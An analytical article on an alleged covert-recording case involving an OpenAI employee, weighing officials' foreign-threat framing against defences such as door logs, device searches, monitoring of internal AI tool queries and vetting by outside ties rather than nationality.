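The camera in the conference room is the only new physical measure OpenAI is known to have taken. The larger programme began earlier, so it was not a response to the case. In August, according to AsiaOne, the executive Thibault Sottiaux moved a quarter of OpenAI's production engineers to security work. On 2 November OpenAI announced another "security sprint", in which researchers from the security firm Cathedral will use OpenAI's models to look for weaknesses in its systems. The company also plans to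 more than quadruple what it pays outsiders for reporting critical flaws, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Details Security Sprint as Reuters Reports Earlier Staff Warnings* (2026).

These are sensible measures against hackers, but a search for software flaws would not normally find a recorder behind a television. OpenAI may also have tightened security at its offices without announcing it, since companies have good reason not to publish how they search their rooms.

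### How US officials presented the case

Officials presented the arrest as far more significant than the charge itself. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, said it showed why winning "the global super intelligence race" mattered for national security, and praised President Trump for creating a Super Intelligence Force. FBI Director Kash Patel said Alfozan had allegedly tried to capture communications about OpenAI's "super intelligence technology". The Trump administration told federal agencies in September 2026 to use that term for AI in general, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explained in *What's In A Name?* (2026), so Patel was not claiming that OpenAI had built a machine smarter than people.

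Patel also called the protection of American AI one of the FBI's "highest counterintelligence priorities". Craig Missakian, the US Attorney, spoke of prosecuting "those who seek to steal our technology, as alleged in the complaint", but the complaint charges only the recording offence, not theft.

A hidden recorder in a room used for government briefings is a good reason to open a counterintelligence investigation, and officers cannot wait for proof of a foreign recipient before they do. But officials were telling the public about a foreign threat when the evidence pointed to someone inside the building. Six weeks later, prosecutors still had not alleged that anyone abroad had received the recordings.

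None of the three officials proposed a new rule on hiring or vetting in these statements. Their emphasis on foreign threats may still make employers wary of hiring foreign engineers.

### Which defences bear on this case?

Controlling access to the room is the most obvious measure and the least burdensome. Alfozan had no authority to enter the executive conference room, but a camera filmed him walking in on 5 October. Either he could already get in, or OpenAI left the room open to him while it was investigating. If a booking rule was all that kept people out in September, a lock that records who opens it would have been a real improvement. Such a lock is slightly inconvenient, and the privacy loss is small because the log covers one door.

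Regular searches for hidden devices might also have worked, particularly if a recorder stayed in the room for most of September. Governments go further and ban phones from rooms where officials discuss secrets. An AI company could do the same for a few meetings without much trouble, but doing it for every meeting would be miserable, and staff who depend on their phones and laptops would probably ignore the rule.

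Controls on company computers may not have prevented the alleged Dropbox uploads. OpenAI can block personal storage services on its own machines, and the Financial Times reported in 2025 that it already required approval for outside internet connections. But prosecutors say the audio was on Alfozan's personal computer, and if he uploaded it from home, those controls would not have applied. An employer could insist on monitoring employees' own devices, but that would expose family photographs and medical messages to catch a very rare offender.

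The most attractive defence is to monitor what staff ask internal AI tools, since the logs already exist. OpenAI now monitors all internal uses of its models that involve tools, such as searching files or running code, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). OpenAI described this monitoring in *Managing frontier AI risk*, a November publication about the danger of models misbehaving. The same records could probably also reveal an employee who keeps asking where executives meet foreign ministers.

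Using them that way would change the purpose of the monitoring. People ask an assistant about things they would not ask a manager, such as parental leave, workplace complaints and whether a project is safe. An employee who expects security staff to read those questions may stop asking them, and the company would lose some of the early warnings it most needs. A narrower arrangement seems better, though it would miss some spies. The company would flag repeated searches for executives' movements or confidential meetings, require a second person to approve any closer look, and keep the results from the employee's manager.

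Limiting information to the employees who need it might improve security more than monitoring them, because it also reduces what an honest employee can leak by accident. But it makes research harder. EconoTimes, summarising Reuters, reports that the comparatively open practices at OpenAI and Anthropic help the companies recruit and encourage creative work. A researcher who cannot see a neighbouring project may repeat its mistakes or fail to notice that it is dangerous.

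Even strict controls leave some trusted people with access. Anthropic did not promise that the security standard it adopted in May 2025 for its most capable models would protect against sophisticated insiders. That standard covered model weights, which are easier to secure than conversations.

### Should companies vet foreign staff more closely?

The argument for closer vetting is that some governments pressure their citizens abroad, or the relatives those citizens have left at home, and an AI company would be negligent to ignore it. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher whom OpenAI fired in 2024, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that year that he had warned the board about security. By his account, human resources staff told him that worrying about Chinese espionage was racist and unconstructive. If that is accurate, OpenAI treated a reasonable concern about a government as an insult to a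 group of employees.

Nationality is nonetheless a poor way to choose whom to watch. Almost every foreign engineer is innocent, so screening by nationality mostly produces false alarms. It also misses US citizens such as Ahmad Abouammo, whom a jury convicted of acting as a Saudi agent at Twitter. Federal law also generally forbids employers to reject applicants because of their national origin. Export rules can restrict which foreign nationals may see certain technology even inside the United States, but they exempt permanent residents, and Alfozan had been one since 2020.

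Broad suspicion has already done damage in universities. In 2018 the Justice Department began the China Initiative, a campaign against Chinese economic espionage that led to several failed prosecutions of academics. The department ended the programme in 2022, after critics said it encouraged bias. *Caught in the Crossfire* (2023), by Yu Xie and colleagues, reports a survey of about 1,300 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities, conducted between December 2021 and March 2022. Of the respondents, 72% did not feel safe as academic researchers and 61% had thought about leaving the country. They were not a random sample, so the figures may be high, but an AI company that lost even a fraction of its foreign researchers would help its competitors.

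This case suggests that outside ties would be a better test. Alfozan had a publicly announced role at Raed Ventures and, allegedly, private contact with a ministry that was dealing with his employer. OpenAI could require everyone, whatever their nationality, to declare outside investment roles and private contact with any government the company deals with. Some employees would find this intrusive, especially those with relatives in public service. A dishonest employee could leave the contacts out, but if the company found out, the omission would be grounds for a closer look.
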